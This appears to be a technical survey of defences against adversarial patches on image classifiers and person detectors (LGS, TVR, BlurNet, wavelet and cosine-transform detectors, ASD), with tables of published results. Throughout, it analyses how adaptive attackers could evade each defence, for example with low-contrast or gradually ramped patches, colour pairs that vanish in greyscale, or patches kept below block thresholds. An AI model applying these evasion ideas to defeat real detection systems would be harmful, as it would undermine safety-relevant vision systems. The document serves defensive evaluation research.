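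An attacker may not need gradients. *PatchAttack* (2020) describes a black-box attack that finds textured patches by reinforcement learning. LGS made these patches slightly larger and slightly less successful, but the paper concludes that LGS "clearly fails to defend" against them.

*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) still describes LGS as the most resistant to BPDA among defences against localised attacks. This description fairly reflects the 2018 comparison, but it is not evidence that LGS withstands an attacker who knows about it.

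### Scoring blocks by their total variation

Sharma, Munz and Narayan (2023), in *Assist Is Just as Important as the Goal*, use TV itself to find patches. Their defence, TV-based image resurfacing (TVR), divides an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 64 blocks, each 28 pixels wide. It computes the TV of every block separately for red, green and blue, because an attack may affect one colour more than the others. In each colour, a block counts as an outlier if its TV exceeds

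$$Q_3+1.5\,(Q_3-Q_1),$$

where a quarter of the blocks score below $Q_1$ and a quarter score above $Q_3$. The defence blanks the outliers, and a generative network fills the gaps with plausible content. The printed algorithm has the comparison reversed, which would blank the ordinary blocks, but the text describes it correctly.

Suppose the blocks of an image have TV quartiles of 60 and 120, so the threshold is 210. In a block of random noise, the 1,512 pairs of neighbouring pixels differ by a third on average, so its TV is about 504 and the block is an outlier. A smooth ramp from black to white has a TV of only 28. If noise fills one quarter of a plain block, the TV is around 130 and the block stays. TVR can therefore miss the edges of a patch, although Sharma and colleagues found that it could restore the right label without covering the whole patch.

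They tested TVR on six classifiers with ten ready-made patches from the ImageNet-Patch benchmark. Average accuracy under attack rose from 42.4% to 60.1%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 69.9% to 66.7%. The paper reports the rise in accuracy under attack as 42%, which is relative to the starting value. The patches were fairly weak, producing the attacker's chosen label only 9% of the time even without a defence.

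Blanking and repair both improved the classifier's accuracy. Across the ten patches and the unattacked images, the correct label was among the classifier's top three 54% of the time without TVR, 70% with blanking alone and 79% with both. In a small physical test with a joystick and a sandal, the correct label was in the top three in two of ten cases without TVR and nine of ten with blanking alone.

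In another experiment, each image contained up to four patches, each covering about 5% of the image. The table shows the average number of correct answers per 100 images across the six classifiers.

| Defence | Clean | One patch | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8 | 41.5 | 13.3 | 8.5 | 4.3 |
| LGS | 66.8 | 58.2 | 43.7 | 25.3 | 14.2 |
| TVR | 66.8 | 61.7 | 49.7 | 37.3 | 22.8 |

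TVR was only slightly better than LGS with one patch, but its lead grew with two and three. Both did badly with four patches. The paper attributes this to how much of the scene the patches hide and how hard it is to repair the hidden parts.

The outlier rule may be another reason. A patch of this size is about 50 pixels wide and often touches nine blocks, so four patches can touch 36 of the 64. Once more than a quarter of the blocks have high scores, $Q_3$ is itself a patch score. If $Q_1$ were 60 and $Q_3$ were 400, the threshold would be 910, and even a block of pure noise would fall below it.

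Sharma and colleagues found little difference between white-box and black-box patches, which they attribute to TVR measuring only pixel variation. But their white-box attacker knew the classifier, not the defence, and they did not report an attack optimised against TVR. They say the defence works as long as the patch scores above the threshold. An attacker could try to keep the score below it by penalising the TV of each block.

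### Filtering inside the network

In *BlurNet*, Raju and Lipasti (2019) moved the smoothing from the image to the network's first layer. They wanted to stop an attack that puts optimised black and white stickers on stop signs. The frequency spectrum of a sign with stickers looked much like a clean sign's, so they doubted that filtering the image would help. But the stickers produced sharp spikes in the first layer's feature maps, which record how strongly each filter responds at each position.

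Their classifier was a small four-layer network trained on 18 types of US road sign, and the attack tests used 40 photographs of stop signs. They first made stickers against the ordinary network, then added a fixed blur at different points.

| Blur | Clean signs correct (%) | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 90 |
| Image, 3 by 3 | 100 | 87.5 |
| Image, 5 by 5 | 100 | 67.5 |
| Feature maps, 3 by 3 | 100 | 65 |
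| Feature maps, 5 by 5 | 87.5 | 17.5 |

The comparison favours blurring the feature maps over blurring the image. Blurring and the layer's own filters are both convolutions, which give the same result in either order except near the borders, so the gain must come from something else, such as the non-linear step after the filters. The blur on the feature maps may also simply be stronger. If the layer shrinks the image, a 5 by 5 blur on its output covers a wider area than the same blur on the image, and the two rows do not compare equally strong filters.

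Blurring later layers reduced accuracy, because their feature maps naturally contain more high-frequency information. Even in the first layer, a fixed blur made the classifier less confident, so Raju and Lipasti tried to make the network learn smooth feature maps during training. One version adds a TV penalty to the classifier's loss:

$$\min\;J+\frac{\alpha}{NK}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K}TV_{abs}(F_{n,k})$$

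Here $J$ is the usual classification loss, $F_{n,k}$ is the $k$-th first-layer feature map for image $n$, and $\alpha$ is the penalty's weight. The penalty is the same one attackers use, but here it lowers the TV of the feature maps instead of the patch.

They then ran a white-box attack towards each of the 17 other sign types, and an adaptive attack designed for each defence. The table gives the highest success rate across the targets, and the ordinary test accuracy. The high-frequency penalty, a related method, penalises the difference between each feature map and its moving average.

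| Training | Test accuracy (%) | White-box attack (%) | Adaptive attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91 | 90 | Not applicable |
| Learned 5 by 5 blur | 86.3 | 47.5 | 75 |
| Learned 7 by 7 blur | 87 | 30 | 20 |
| High-frequency penalty | 84.5 | 10 | 47.5 |
| TV penalty, $\alpha=10^{-4}$ | 85.6 | 17.5 | 20 |
| TV penalty, $\alpha=10^{-5}$ | 82.3 | 30 | 25 |

In the paper's headline result, attack success fell from 90% with ordinary training to 20% with the stronger TV penalty. Averaged over all targets, it fell from 49.18% to 8.33%.

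The evidence does not support Raju and Lipasti's view that 20% is an upper limit on the attack. For the TV models, their adaptive attack adds the TV of the feature maps to the attacker's loss. This constrains the attacker, who has no need to keep the feature maps smooth. Against the weaker TV penalty, the adaptive attack did worse than the ordinary white-box attack. Against the stronger penalty, the adaptive attack changed the image only about a fifth as much (0.044 compared with 0.224), so the added term may have held the attack back. The difference between 17.5% and 20% is also only one of the 40 photographs.

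BlurNet offers no protection against faint noise across the whole image. An attack that could change every pixel by up to 8/255 succeeded 100% of the time against every version. Raju and Lipasti expected this because they had designed BlurNet for localised changes. The TV penalty's results on stop signs are promising, but they come from a small network, and confirming them would require testing against a stronger attack.

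### False alarms on leaves, text and clothing

Foliage, printed text and patterned clothing also contain strong pixel differences. *DefensiveDR* (2023) lists high false positive rates among the limitations of patch defences such as LGS. *Defending Adversarial Patches via Joint Region Localizing and Inpainting* (2023) states that smoothing gradients often removes evidence for the correct class.

This can happen easily with the parameters LGS uses. Suppose a person wears a shirt with black and white vertical stripes, each seven pixels wide in the image, and no other edge is stronger than theirs. Every 15-pixel block within the shirt contains at least two stripe edges, so its average gradient is at least 2/15, or 0.13, above the threshold of 0.1. Small black text on white paper would also exceed it.

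Low-contrast scenes can also cause false alarms, because LGS divides each image's gradients by the largest one in that image. If the largest difference between neighbouring pixels in a foggy photograph is 0.1, grass with an average difference of 0.02 scores about 0.2, and LGS darkens it.

TVR compares blocks with one another, so it makes different mistakes from LGS. LGS could select most of a photograph full of leaves, whereas TVR may find no outliers in it because TV is high almost everywhere. TVR is more likely to treat a single bush against a clear sky, or a small sign on a plain wall, as an outlier.

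The tests of LGS measured its effect on clean accuracy, not separate false alarm rates for leaves, text or clothing. The cost varied considerably between classifiers and settings:

| Test | Classifier | Without LGS (%) | With LGS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naseer and colleagues | Inception v3 | 75.61 | 71.05 |
| Yu and colleagues | Inception v3 | 77.9 | 75.0 |
| Yu and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 69.8 |
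| Yu and colleagues | MobileNet-V2 | 71.6 | 65.3 |
| Cheng and Wang, $\lambda=2.3$ | Inception v3 | 78.70 | 77.66 |
| Cheng and Wang, $\lambda=3.5$ | VGG16 | 72.24 | 64.28 |

Cheng and Wang set the block threshold at 0.2 instead of 0.1, which probably explains why Inception v3 lost so little accuracy in their test.

These losses are likely to understate how often LGS changes harmless detail. On the striped shirt, LGS would mainly blacken pixels along the edges of the stripes, and a classifier might still recognise the picture. Cheng and Wang compared 1,000 images before and after LGS using a structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images. The average was 0.971, so most images changed only a little. A false alarm in TVR does more damage, because it replaces all 784 pixels of a block with generated content in at least one colour channel.

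Cheng and Wang tried to reduce what they call "false smoothing" by also using a saliency map, which shows the pixels that most affect the classifier's output. Their better variant darkens a pixel only if both the gradient map and the saliency map select it. With VGG16 and $\lambda=3.5$, this raised clean accuracy from 64.28% to 68.20% and the similarity index to 0.987. The method did not notably improve results with Inception v3, and it has to run the classifier twice.

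A defence that relies on a saliency map can do badly on clean images, where the most important region is usually the object itself. In tests by Naseer and colleagues, digital watermarking, an earlier defence of this kind, had an accuracy of 67.70% with a 42-pixel patch but only 52.77% with no patch.

Block size also affects the number of false alarms. Sharma and colleagues varied TVR's blocks from 7 to 112 pixels wide. With the smallest blocks, TVR masked more clean regions and clean accuracy fell considerably. With the largest, it had only four blocks to compare, so patches were less likely to stand out. They chose 28 pixels because it gave the highest accuracy under attack, but they note that the best size depends on the size of the patch, which a defender would have to guess.

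False alarms could harm person detectors more than these ImageNet results suggest. If the defence mistakes a patterned shirt for a patch and smooths it, it alters the appearance of the person the detector has to find, whereas smoothing background leaves by mistake may not affect the detection.

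## How do wavelet and cosine transforms locate a patch?

A defence can locate a patch by transforming small areas of an image and marking those with unusually large detail coefficients. These defences catch most strong patches made by attackers who did not know about the defence. Attackers who do know about it have more success, although a 2026 wavelet defence still worked fairly well against them when its designers combined it with an adversarially trained detector.

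### Reading what a wavelet filter removes

Arvinte, Tewfik and Vishwanath (2020), in *Detecting Patch Adversarial Attacks with Image Residuals*, clean the image with a wavelet filter and then examine what the filter took out. The image residual is

$$R(x)=x-g(x;\sigma),$$

where $g$ is the denoiser and $\sigma$ is its estimate of the noise in the image. A larger $\sigma$ gives a smoother copy and leaves more in the residual.

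Wavelet denoisers shrink the detail coefficients towards zero. The simplest version removes up to a fixed amount $t$ from each coefficient, and the removed part forms the residual. A plain wall leaves almost nothing in the residual, and the outline of a real object leaves a thin line, while a noisy patch reaches the limit across most of its area. Arvinte and colleagues used a more elaborate Bayesian version, but the patch still appeared as a distinct block in the average residuals of 200 attacked pictures, even in the centre of the picture, where the edges of real objects usually lie.

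A small neural network with two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer then classifies the residual as clean or attacked. The researchers trained it on CIFAR-10 pictures, which are 32 pixels wide, with faint patches measuring 4 to 8 pixels on each side. These patches changed pixels by at most 8/255 or 16/255. The researchers also included clean pictures with random noise as harmless examples, so that the network would not treat all noise as an attack.

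They then tested the detector on patches whose makers knew the classifier, VGG-19, but not the detector. The table shows the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the detector scores a random attacked picture higher than a random clean one. Guessing would give 50%. The comparison method, local intrinsic dimensionality, uses the distances between a picture and its nearest neighbours in the training set.

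| Largest change per pixel | Attacks that fooled VGG-19 (%) | AUC, residuals (%) | AUC, comparison (%) | False alarms when catching 95% (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 15.89 | 93.38 | 81.07 | 25.75 |
| 16/255 | 25.55 | 98.20 | 77.37 | 6.67 |
| 64/255 | 62.77 | 99.95 | 63.47 | 0.03 |
| No limit | 82.21 | 99.99 | 63.68 | 0.00 |

The residual detector was best at finding the most damaging patches, although it was trained only on faint ones. The faintest patches were harder to find but rarely fooled the classifier.

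Very small patches may also evade detection because they leave little residual. Arvinte and colleagues therefore added a confidence rule, which also flags an image if the classifier's two highest scores are too close together. Of 2,700 attempts to change a classification by altering a single pixel, 300 succeeded against the classifier, and only two of those also escaped the detector and the confidence rule.

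### Attackers who try many positions

These averages are less reassuring if the attacker can move the patch. Arvinte and colleagues let an attacker who knew nothing about the detector try every position in each picture, with no limit on pixel values. At the default confidence setting, the detector caught the patch at every position in only 8% of the pictures. The paper counts 676 positions, so a miss rate of about 0.4% at each would produce this result if the misses were independent. A stricter confidence rule raised that share to half, but also raised the false alarm rate to 17%.

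They also tested an adaptive attacker who knew the classifier, the detector and all their settings. This attacker optimised a 6 by 6 patch to produce a chosen wrong label without triggering the detector, at 40 positions in each of 256 pictures.

| Adaptive attack | Average success (%) | Success at one or more of 40 positions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the total change small | 22.82 | 72.65 |
| No limit on the change | 32.05 | 87.80 |

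The researchers note that the average success rates are lower than the 50.1% and 46.3% that similar attacks achieved against the classifier alone. But those earlier attacks would rarely have passed the detector, which caught 85.62% of the restricted patches and 98.55% of the unrestricted ones. If it caught the same shares of the patches that fooled the classifier, only about 7% and 0.7% of the earlier attacks would have beaten both. On that assumption, knowing about the detector raised the unrestricted attacker's success rate from under 1% to 32%.

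The last column also shows that some pictures are much easier to attack than others. About a quarter of them resisted the restricted attack at all 40 positions, whereas almost none would have done so if every position had an independent 23% chance of success.

A stronger attack may have been possible. The denoiser has no useful gradient, so the attack used a straight-through estimate, applied to the residual $x-g(x)$ instead of the denoiser. Treating the denoiser as the identity would have made the residual zero and left the attacker with no gradient. Under simple shrinkage, the estimate is right for coefficients that the filter removes entirely but wrong for larger ones, whose contribution to the residual no longer grows with their size.

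Arvinte and colleagues predicted that an adaptive attacker would make smoother but somewhat weaker patches. They saw smoother textures and colour gradients in the patches from the adaptive attack, but did not measure the smoothness. A 6 by 6 patch also has much less room for broad patterns than a patch on a person in a large photograph.

An attacker who can't obtain the detector may succeed much less often. In another test, the attacker trained a substitute detector that agreed with the real one 98% of the time. Patches made against this substitute fooled the real classifier every time, but only 15.22% got past both the real classifier and the real detector.

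### Scoring windows with a cosine transform

A defender can also use a fixed rule instead of a trained network. Feng, Jha and Prakash (2022), in *Constraining the Attack Space of Machine Learning Models with Distribution Clamping*, search for areas where the cosine transform has large high-frequency coefficients. In the form that *Frequency-Tuned Universal Adversarial Attacks* (2020) gives, with 8 by 8 blocks, the transform is

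$$X(k_1,k_2)=\sum_{n_1=0}^{7}\sum_{n_2=0}^{7}x(n_1,n_2)\,w_{k_1}w_{k_2}\cos\frac{\pi(2n_1+1)k_1}{16}\cos\frac{\pi(2n_2+1)k_2}{16}.$$

Here $x(n_1,n_2)$ is a pixel value and $w_k$ is a scaling factor, equal to $\sqrt{1/8}$ for $k=0$ and $1/2$ otherwise. Each block gives 64 coefficients, from $X(0,0)$ for the average brightness to $X(7,7)$ for the finest detail in both directions. Feng and colleagues slide an 8 by 8 window across the image to keep track of positions.

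Their rule has five steps:

1. At every position, add up the sizes of the 16 coefficients for which both $k_1$ and $k_2$ are at least 4.
2. Set the sum to zero if a depth map shows a sharp change in distance inside the window.
3. Apply a median filter 17 pixels wide to the resulting map.
4. Lower a threshold in stages until a connected region of at least 500 pixels exceeds it, and take the largest such region.
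5. Black out a rectangle around this region if the region covers at least 3,000 pixels, fills at least 70% of the rectangle, and the rectangle has an average sum of at least 300.

The table applies the first step to four simple windows with pixel values from 0 to 255.

| Window | Sum |
|---|---|
| One-pixel checkerboard, black and white | 1,529 |
| Completely random pixels | about 940 |
| One-pixel stripes, black and white | 0 |
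| Ramp from black to white | 0 |

Random noise scores three times the required 300, and a checkerboard reaches 300 if its two shades differ by about 50 levels out of 255. Vertical or horizontal stripes score zero, however fine or strong, because they vary in only one direction and the sum includes only coefficients that measure variation in both. This should prevent false alarms on railings and striped shirts, but it would also let through a patch made of such stripes.

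The depth map helps the defence avoid mistaking the outlines of real objects for a patch, since the distance from the camera usually changes at those outlines. It doesn't help with posters or painted signs, because they have no such changes inside them, just like a flat printed patch. It also requires a depth sensor or an estimate of depth, which many cameras don't provide.

### A plain cross defeats the cosine rule

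Feng and colleagues tested the rule on 165 images from the driving simulator CARLA, using a Faster R-CNN detector. The attack raised the number of false objects from 0.81 to 7.2 per image but hardly changed the share of real objects the detector missed. Mean average precision (mAP), the average over object classes, fell from 44.67% to 19.33%.

Two adaptive patches had a plain cross, eight pixels wide, through the middle. The cross was presumably meant to break the noisy region into smaller pieces, because the rule examines only the largest region and ignores small ones. The cross was white in one patch, and in the other the optimiser set its colour using gradients averaged over the cross.

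The researchers also tested the cosine rule together with two colour rules. One blacks out pixels surrounded by many saturated hues, and the other replaces colours that were rare in the training images. When testing with these rules, the researchers adapted the attacks by making the rest of the white-cross patch greyscale and limiting the other patch to permitted colours. The table gives mAP in per cent.

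| Attack | Cosine rule | With the hue rule | With both colour rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.67 | 44.67 | 44.67 |
| Made without knowledge of the defence | 33.67 | 44.33 | 44.33 |
| White cross | 31.33 | 36.67 | 38.00 |
| Cross with an optimised colour | 18.33 | 44.67 | 43.33 |

On its own, the cosine rule recovered only part of the lost precision even against the original patch, and it gave no protection against the cross with an optimised colour. Combining it with the colour rules worked much better, but the colour rules provided most of the protection.

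The combined result is probably too favourable, because the attacker used only 100 optimisation steps and forced the colours back into the permitted range after each one. Feng and colleagues suggest adding the rules to the attack's loss instead, but did not test this.

The rule caused few false alarms in the simulator. It changed an average of 46 harmless pixels per test image, compared with 6,678 in attacked images. Real streets may contain more posters, foliage and printed text than a simulator shows, so the false alarm rate there could be higher.

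### How ASD combines several scales

Adversarial Spectrum Defense (ASD), which Zhang and colleagues published in April 2026, looks for coarse patterns as well as fine ones. It converts the image to greyscale and applies the Haar wavelet transform at three levels. For each block of two by two values $a, b$ (top) and $c, d$ (bottom), the transform computes

$$D^h=\tfrac12(b+d-a-c),\quad D^v=\tfrac12(c+d-a-b),\quad D^d=\tfrac12(a+d-b-c),\quad A=\tfrac12(a+b+c+d).$$

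Here $D^h$, $D^v$ and $D^d$ are the horizontal, vertical and diagonal details, and $A$ is the coarse copy. ASD combines the three details into one strength, $F=\sqrt{(D^h)^2+(D^v)^2+(D^d)^2}$, and averages it over the surrounding 3 by 3 positions. It marks a position at level $i$ if the averaged strength exceeds

$$\theta_i=2^{i-1}\times 0.17.$$

The thresholds are therefore 0.17, 0.34 and 0.68. They double to match the Haar coefficients, whose scale doubles at every level.

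The method is easy to work through by hand without the 3 by 3 averaging. In a one-pixel checkerboard of 0s and 1s, every block has rows 0, 1 and 1, 0. Each block's horizontal and vertical details are 0 and its diagonal detail is −1, so $F$ is 1 and ASD marks the whole pattern at level 1. Every block also has an $A$ of 1, so the coarse copy is flat and has no detail at levels 2 and 3.

A ramp produces its largest coefficients at the coarser levels. If brightness rises from 0 to 1 over eight pixels, each step is 1/7, so $F$ is 0.14 at level 1, just below the threshold. The coarse copy has the values 1/7, 5/7, 9/7 and 13/7. Its steps are 4/7, so $F$ is 0.57 at level 2 and ASD marks the ramp. In general, for a ramp with a step of $s$, $F$ is $4^{i-1}s$ at level $i$, which grows faster than the threshold.

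| Width of a ramp from 0 to 1 (pixels) | Level 1 (threshold 0.17) | Level 2 (0.34) | Level 3 (0.68) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.14 | 0.57 | 2.29 |
| 16 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 1.07 |
| 25 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.67 |

ASD detects the 16-pixel ramp only at level 3 and misses the 25-pixel ramp altogether. A pattern can therefore change from black to white without triggering the mask if it does so gradually enough.

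The averaging step also leaves some sharp edges unmarked. A single vertical edge fills one of the three columns in the 3 by 3 square, so ASD marks it only if the brightness changes by more than about 0.51. The outlines of many real objects therefore go unmarked, and so would stripes at least 24 pixels wide whose two shades differ by 0.5.

ASD enlarges the masks from all three levels to the size of the image, combines them, and applies a Gaussian blur to every pixel that any of them covers. Blurring removes the fine pattern but keeps the broad colours. If ASD mistakes a patterned shirt for a patch, blurring the shirt therefore does less harm than blacking it out, and Zhang and colleagues argue that detectors rarely need the shirt's pattern to recognise the person.

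When someone is far away, their whole outline can count as coarse detail, so ASD may blur the person along with the patch if its mask includes the coarse levels. ASD therefore runs the detector on four versions of the image, one without a mask and three with masks that include one, two or three levels. It then merges the boxes and removes duplicates.

Merging helps against patches that hide people, because the attacker has to hide the person in all four versions. It would probably help much less against patches that create false objects, like the one in CARLA, because a false box found in the unmasked version would stay in the merged result unless it overlapped a better one.

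### Three adaptive attacks on ASD

Zhang and colleagues designed three attacks that use full knowledge of ASD. The direct attack computes gradients through the detector and the blur. Another adds a penalty on the squared detail coefficients,

$$L_{DWT}=\sum_{i=1}^{3}\frac{1}{2^i}\left(\|D_i^h\|^2+\|D_i^v\|^2+\|D_i^d\|^2\right),$$

with a weight of 1. The limited-contrast attack has no penalty but keeps every pixel value between 0.415 and 0.585. The table gives the AP50 of Faster R-CNN against AdvPatch. Without any patch, ASD's AP50 was about 96% with either version of the detector.

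| Adaptive attack | Standard detector (%) | Adversarially trained detector (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 71.68 | 90.04 |
| Penalty on wavelet detail | 71.85 | 88.00 |
| Limited contrast | 58.78 | 92.71 |

Limited contrast worked best on the standard detector because it guarantees that the pattern inside the patch stays unmasked. If pixel values span a range $r$, the strength at level $i$ can't exceed $2^{i-1}r$. A range of 0.17 can therefore reach the threshold at every level but never exceed it. ASD may still blur the border where the patch meets the clothing, but otherwise the patch is optimised as if the detector were undefended, so it can contain arbitrarily fine detail.

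The penalty does not guarantee this. Any detail still above the threshold gets blurred. Detail already below the threshold still adds to the loss, so the optimiser reduces it further, which harms the attack without making the patch any harder to find. The penalty is much like squared TV but also covers coarser scales.

The weight of 1 is also hard to interpret. On a 300 by 300 patch, a one-pixel checkerboard with a contrast of 0.17 has a penalty of about 325 if the code sums the coefficients, as the printed formula does, and this would overwhelm an attack loss based on a score between 0 and 1. If the code averages over the pixels, the penalty is about 0.004 and may barely affect the patch. The direct and penalised attacks gave almost the same result on the standard detector, which would fit too weak a penalty. The researchers tested only one weight, so a better-chosen one could produce a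 stronger attack.

The direct attack is limited because the threshold, unlike the blur, has no gradient. The optimiser can learn which patterns survive blurring, but not how to change a pattern so that ASD doesn't mark it.

Adversarial training reverses the order, making the limited-contrast patch the weakest attack. The detector had trained on changes of up to 8/255, or 0.031, while the limited-contrast patch can differ from mid-grey by up to 0.085 in either direction. The training therefore seems to help against faint patterns somewhat stronger than those it included. Zhang and colleagues do not report results for a plain or random patch, so some of the drop from 96% to 88% could come from covering part of the person.

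### Small wavelet detail can hide a large pixel change

Zhang and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for combining ASD with adversarial training. They argue that a patch with small wavelet coefficients can make only small pixel changes, which adversarial training can handle. If that were true, ASD would stop the strong patterns and the adversarially trained detector would resist the rest.

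Their appendix proves the converse, that if no pixel changes by more than $\varepsilon$, no wavelet coefficient of the change exceeds $2^i\varepsilon$ at level $i$. At each level, if the four values in a block are no larger than $B$, both the detail strength and the coarse value are at most $2B$, so the limit doubles from one level to the next. The result does not bound how large a pixel change can be when the coefficients are small.

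A uniform patch, such as a black square on a white shirt, is a counterexample because it changes every pixel it covers by the maximum amount but has zero detail at every level except near its border. The wavelet transform stores the overall brightness in the last coarse copy, which ASD doesn't check.

The argument still fails if the attacker must keep the average brightness of every 8 by 8 block unchanged. Reversing one Haar step adds the coarse value and the three details, with varying signs, and halves the result. Details just below the threshold can therefore move a pixel by $\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\times0.17=0.147$ per level, or 0.44 over three levels, which is about 14 times the change the detector saw in training.

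Converting the image to greyscale can also hide a patch. With the usual conversion weights, pure red and a medium green become the same grey, so a checkerboard of the two has no wavelet detail. The attack with the wavelet penalty could have exploited this if it computed the penalty from the greyscale image, but the paper does not test such patterns separately.

This does not prove that a strong attack exists. A uniform patch has only its colour to optimise and may do little more than cover the person. The results with adversarial training are still good evidence for ASD, but they come from three attacks, and the proof does not extend them to others. Broad, high-contrast patterns are the obvious case to test because they can pass the mask and differ greatly from the changes used in training.

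### What each part contributes

In Zhang and colleagues' ablations, most of which used the adversarially trained detector and AdvPatch, AP50 fell from 88.00% to 78.91% when ASD ran the detector only on the version with all three levels masked. It fell to 75.67% with a single level. The number of levels mattered most when ASD did not merge the versions:

| Levels | Deepest mask only (%) | Merged versions (%) |
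|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.67 | 74.12 |
| 2 | 81.46 | 83.64 |
| 3 | 78.91 | 88.00 |
| 4 | 67.30 | 88.52 |
| 5 | 58.99 | 88.34 |

Without merging, deeper masks eventually did more harm than good, as one would expect if they start to blur whole people. A fourth level added almost nothing with merging, but it would catch the 25-pixel ramp that three levels miss, so a test with smoother patches might give a different result.

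Merging makes detection slower. On an Nvidia RTX 3080, Faster R-CNN took 22.5 milliseconds per image without ASD, 23.3 with a single masked version and 56.8 with all four.

AP50 was stable for thresholds between 0.15 and 0.20, but dropped to 71.21% at 0.05 and 80.91% at 0.30. The researchers chose 0.17 from this test, so the main AdvPatch result benefits slightly from a threshold tuned on the same attack.

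They also replaced the wavelet transform with a Fourier or cosine transform. AP50 fell to 55.50% with the Fourier transform and 55.39% with the cosine transform. The adversarially trained detector scored 55.46% with no mask, so the substitutes contributed nothing. The researchers attribute this to both transforms covering the whole image, so the result is weak evidence about sliding-window rules like that of Feng and colleagues.

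### Re-tests of LGS, Jedi and frequency-domain JPEG

Zhang and colleagues ran all the competing defences themselves. They used the official code for Jedi, which looks for areas of high entropy, where pixel values are unusually unpredictable. For frequency-domain JPEG, a version of JPEG compression adapted to remove adversarial noise, they copied the main function from the official release. They found no official code for LGS, which darkens areas with strong pixel differences, so they wrote their own version.

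The table shows AP50 in per cent under adaptive attacks. AdvTshirt is a larger patch for T-shirts, and "AT" marks the adversarially trained Faster R-CNN.

| Defence | No attack | AdvPatch | AdvTshirt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.21 | 36.99 | 8.93 |
| Frequency-domain JPEG | 90.34 | 30.84 | 6.66 |
| LGS | 95.93 | 24.76 | 3.51 |
| Jedi | 92.67 | 64.40 | 27.36 |
| ASD | 96.34 | 58.78 | 60.16 |
| AT only | 95.96 | 55.46 | 9.59 |
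| Frequency-domain JPEG with AT | 89.92 | 52.59 | 8.04 |
| LGS with AT | 95.04 | 63.27 | 35.41 |
| Jedi with AT | 91.16 | 72.04 | 30.17 |
| ASD with AT | 96.12 | 88.00 | 62.04 |

Frequency-domain JPEG, which is meant for faint noise over the whole image, made the detector slightly worse in every column. LGS also did worse than no defence on the standard detector. This can happen because the attacker can use LGS's darkening to help hide the person.

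Jedi beat ASD on the standard detector against AdvPatch, but it may have faced a weaker attack. The researchers attacked Jedi with the straight-through estimator, which is poorly suited to attacking a defence that removes the patch. ASD's score is its lowest against three attacks designed for it. Against the direct attack alone, ASD scored 71.68%, which is higher than Jedi's score.

ASD's result for AdvTshirt on the standard detector also looks too good. AdvTshirt is larger than AdvPatch and does much more damage to an undefended detector, yet ASD scored slightly higher against AdvTshirt. The paper compares the three attacks only for AdvPatch, so the limited-contrast attack may not have been used for AdvTshirt.

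An independent benchmark by Zheng and colleagues supports the contrast between LGS and Jedi. They tested both on 11 detectors, using patches made without knowledge of the defences. The average AP50 was 30.74% with no defence, 58.85% with Jedi and 71.58% with LGS. When they adapted the attacks to the defences, LGS was easier to bypass than Jedi. They explain that lowering a patch's entropy also weakens it. The benchmark predates ASD, so it offers no independent check on ASD's results.

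ASD also had the best average results with two other adversarially trained detectors, although Zhang and colleagues overstate one of the margins. On YOLOv8, its AP50 averaged 57.81% across two patch and two clothing attacks. They report a 10.15% improvement over previous defences, but this is the gap in percentage points between ASD and adversarial training alone. LGS, the best competitor, averaged 53.14% in their table, so ASD led it by 4.67 points.

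With RF-DETR, a newer detector built on a vision transformer, AdvPatch reduced AP50 only to 72.74% without a defence, and ASD raised it to 89.24%. Such a defence may therefore have less to recover on newer detectors.

ASD reduces detection accuracy on more varied photographs, a drop that does not appear in the tests on pedestrians. On unattacked images from the COCO dataset, which contains 80 kinds of object, a stricter average precision score fell from 0.374 to 0.349.

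### Adversarial clothing

Clothing attacks can spread a pattern over the whole garment, so a defence has no rectangle to find. Zhang and colleagues used AdvTexture, a repeating pattern, and AdvCaT, which uses only four camouflage colours. They rendered both on 3D figures and again assumed that the attacker knows the defence. The table gives Faster R-CNN's AP50 in per cent.

| Defence | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
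|---|---|---|
| None | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| ASD | 15.86 | 4.71 |
| AT only | 29.08 | 39.59 |
| Frequency-domain JPEG with AT | 25.98 | 39.17 |
| Jedi with AT | 28.59 | 40.65 |
| LGS with AT | 44.63 | 44.10 |
| ASD with AT | 70.08 | 54.64 |

ASD alone gave little protection, but with adversarial training it added 41 points against AdvTexture and 15 against AdvCaT. The smaller gain against AdvCaT fits how the mask works, because a limited set of muted colours keeps the wavelet coefficients low. On YOLOv8, LGS did better than ASD against AdvCaT (60.42% versus 53.07%) when both were combined with adversarial training.

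The researchers also tested ASD on videos of people wearing the real garments indoors and outdoors, using 192 frames per attack. The garments were optimised against an undefended Faster R-CNN. ASD alone raised AP50 from 0.23% to 85.94% for AdvTexture, but only from 5.94% to 18.95% for AdvCaT. Adversarial training alone reached 99.01% for AdvTexture and 100% for AdvCaT, so there was almost no room for the wavelet mask to improve on it. Combining the two reached 100% for both attacks.

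## Does smoothing a patch get it past frequency-based defences?

Smoothing makes a patch harder for a defence such as LGS to find, but rarely hides it completely. A TV penalty added for printing usually leaves enough detail for a defence to detect. Smoothing aimed at evasion works better, and optimising the patch against the whole defence works best, though the resulting patches are not always smooth.

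No published experiment seems to vary the TV weight and record how often a defence then finds the patch. Lian et al., Dimitriu et al. and Guesmi et al. changed or removed the TV term, but none of those comparisons included a defence. The evidence therefore comes from patches that differ in more than smoothness.

### Patches smoothed only for printing

Many attackers add a TV penalty without any defence in mind. Long and colleagues, for example, use it to make printable patches with smooth colour transitions. Zheng and colleagues note that most current patches are trained with a TV loss, so their 2025 benchmark of ready-made patches largely tests this case.

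They also judged that smoothing pixels would not remove such patches, so they changed LGS. They kept its method of locating a patch but filled in the area it found, as they did for other defences. The good result for LGS in that benchmark therefore shows that many TV-smoothed patches can still be located by their strong pixel differences, but not that the original LGS would neutralise them.

Zheng and colleagues also photographed 30 patches with an iPhone from 3, 6 and 9 metres away, under five light levels and at angles up to 90 degrees to either side. In their examples, both LGS and the trained patch detector NAPGuard removed a printed patch. Defences that had done well digitally generally did well on the photographs too. There were only 540 frames, or 18 per patch, but nothing in the results suggests that smoothing and printing together defeat these defences.

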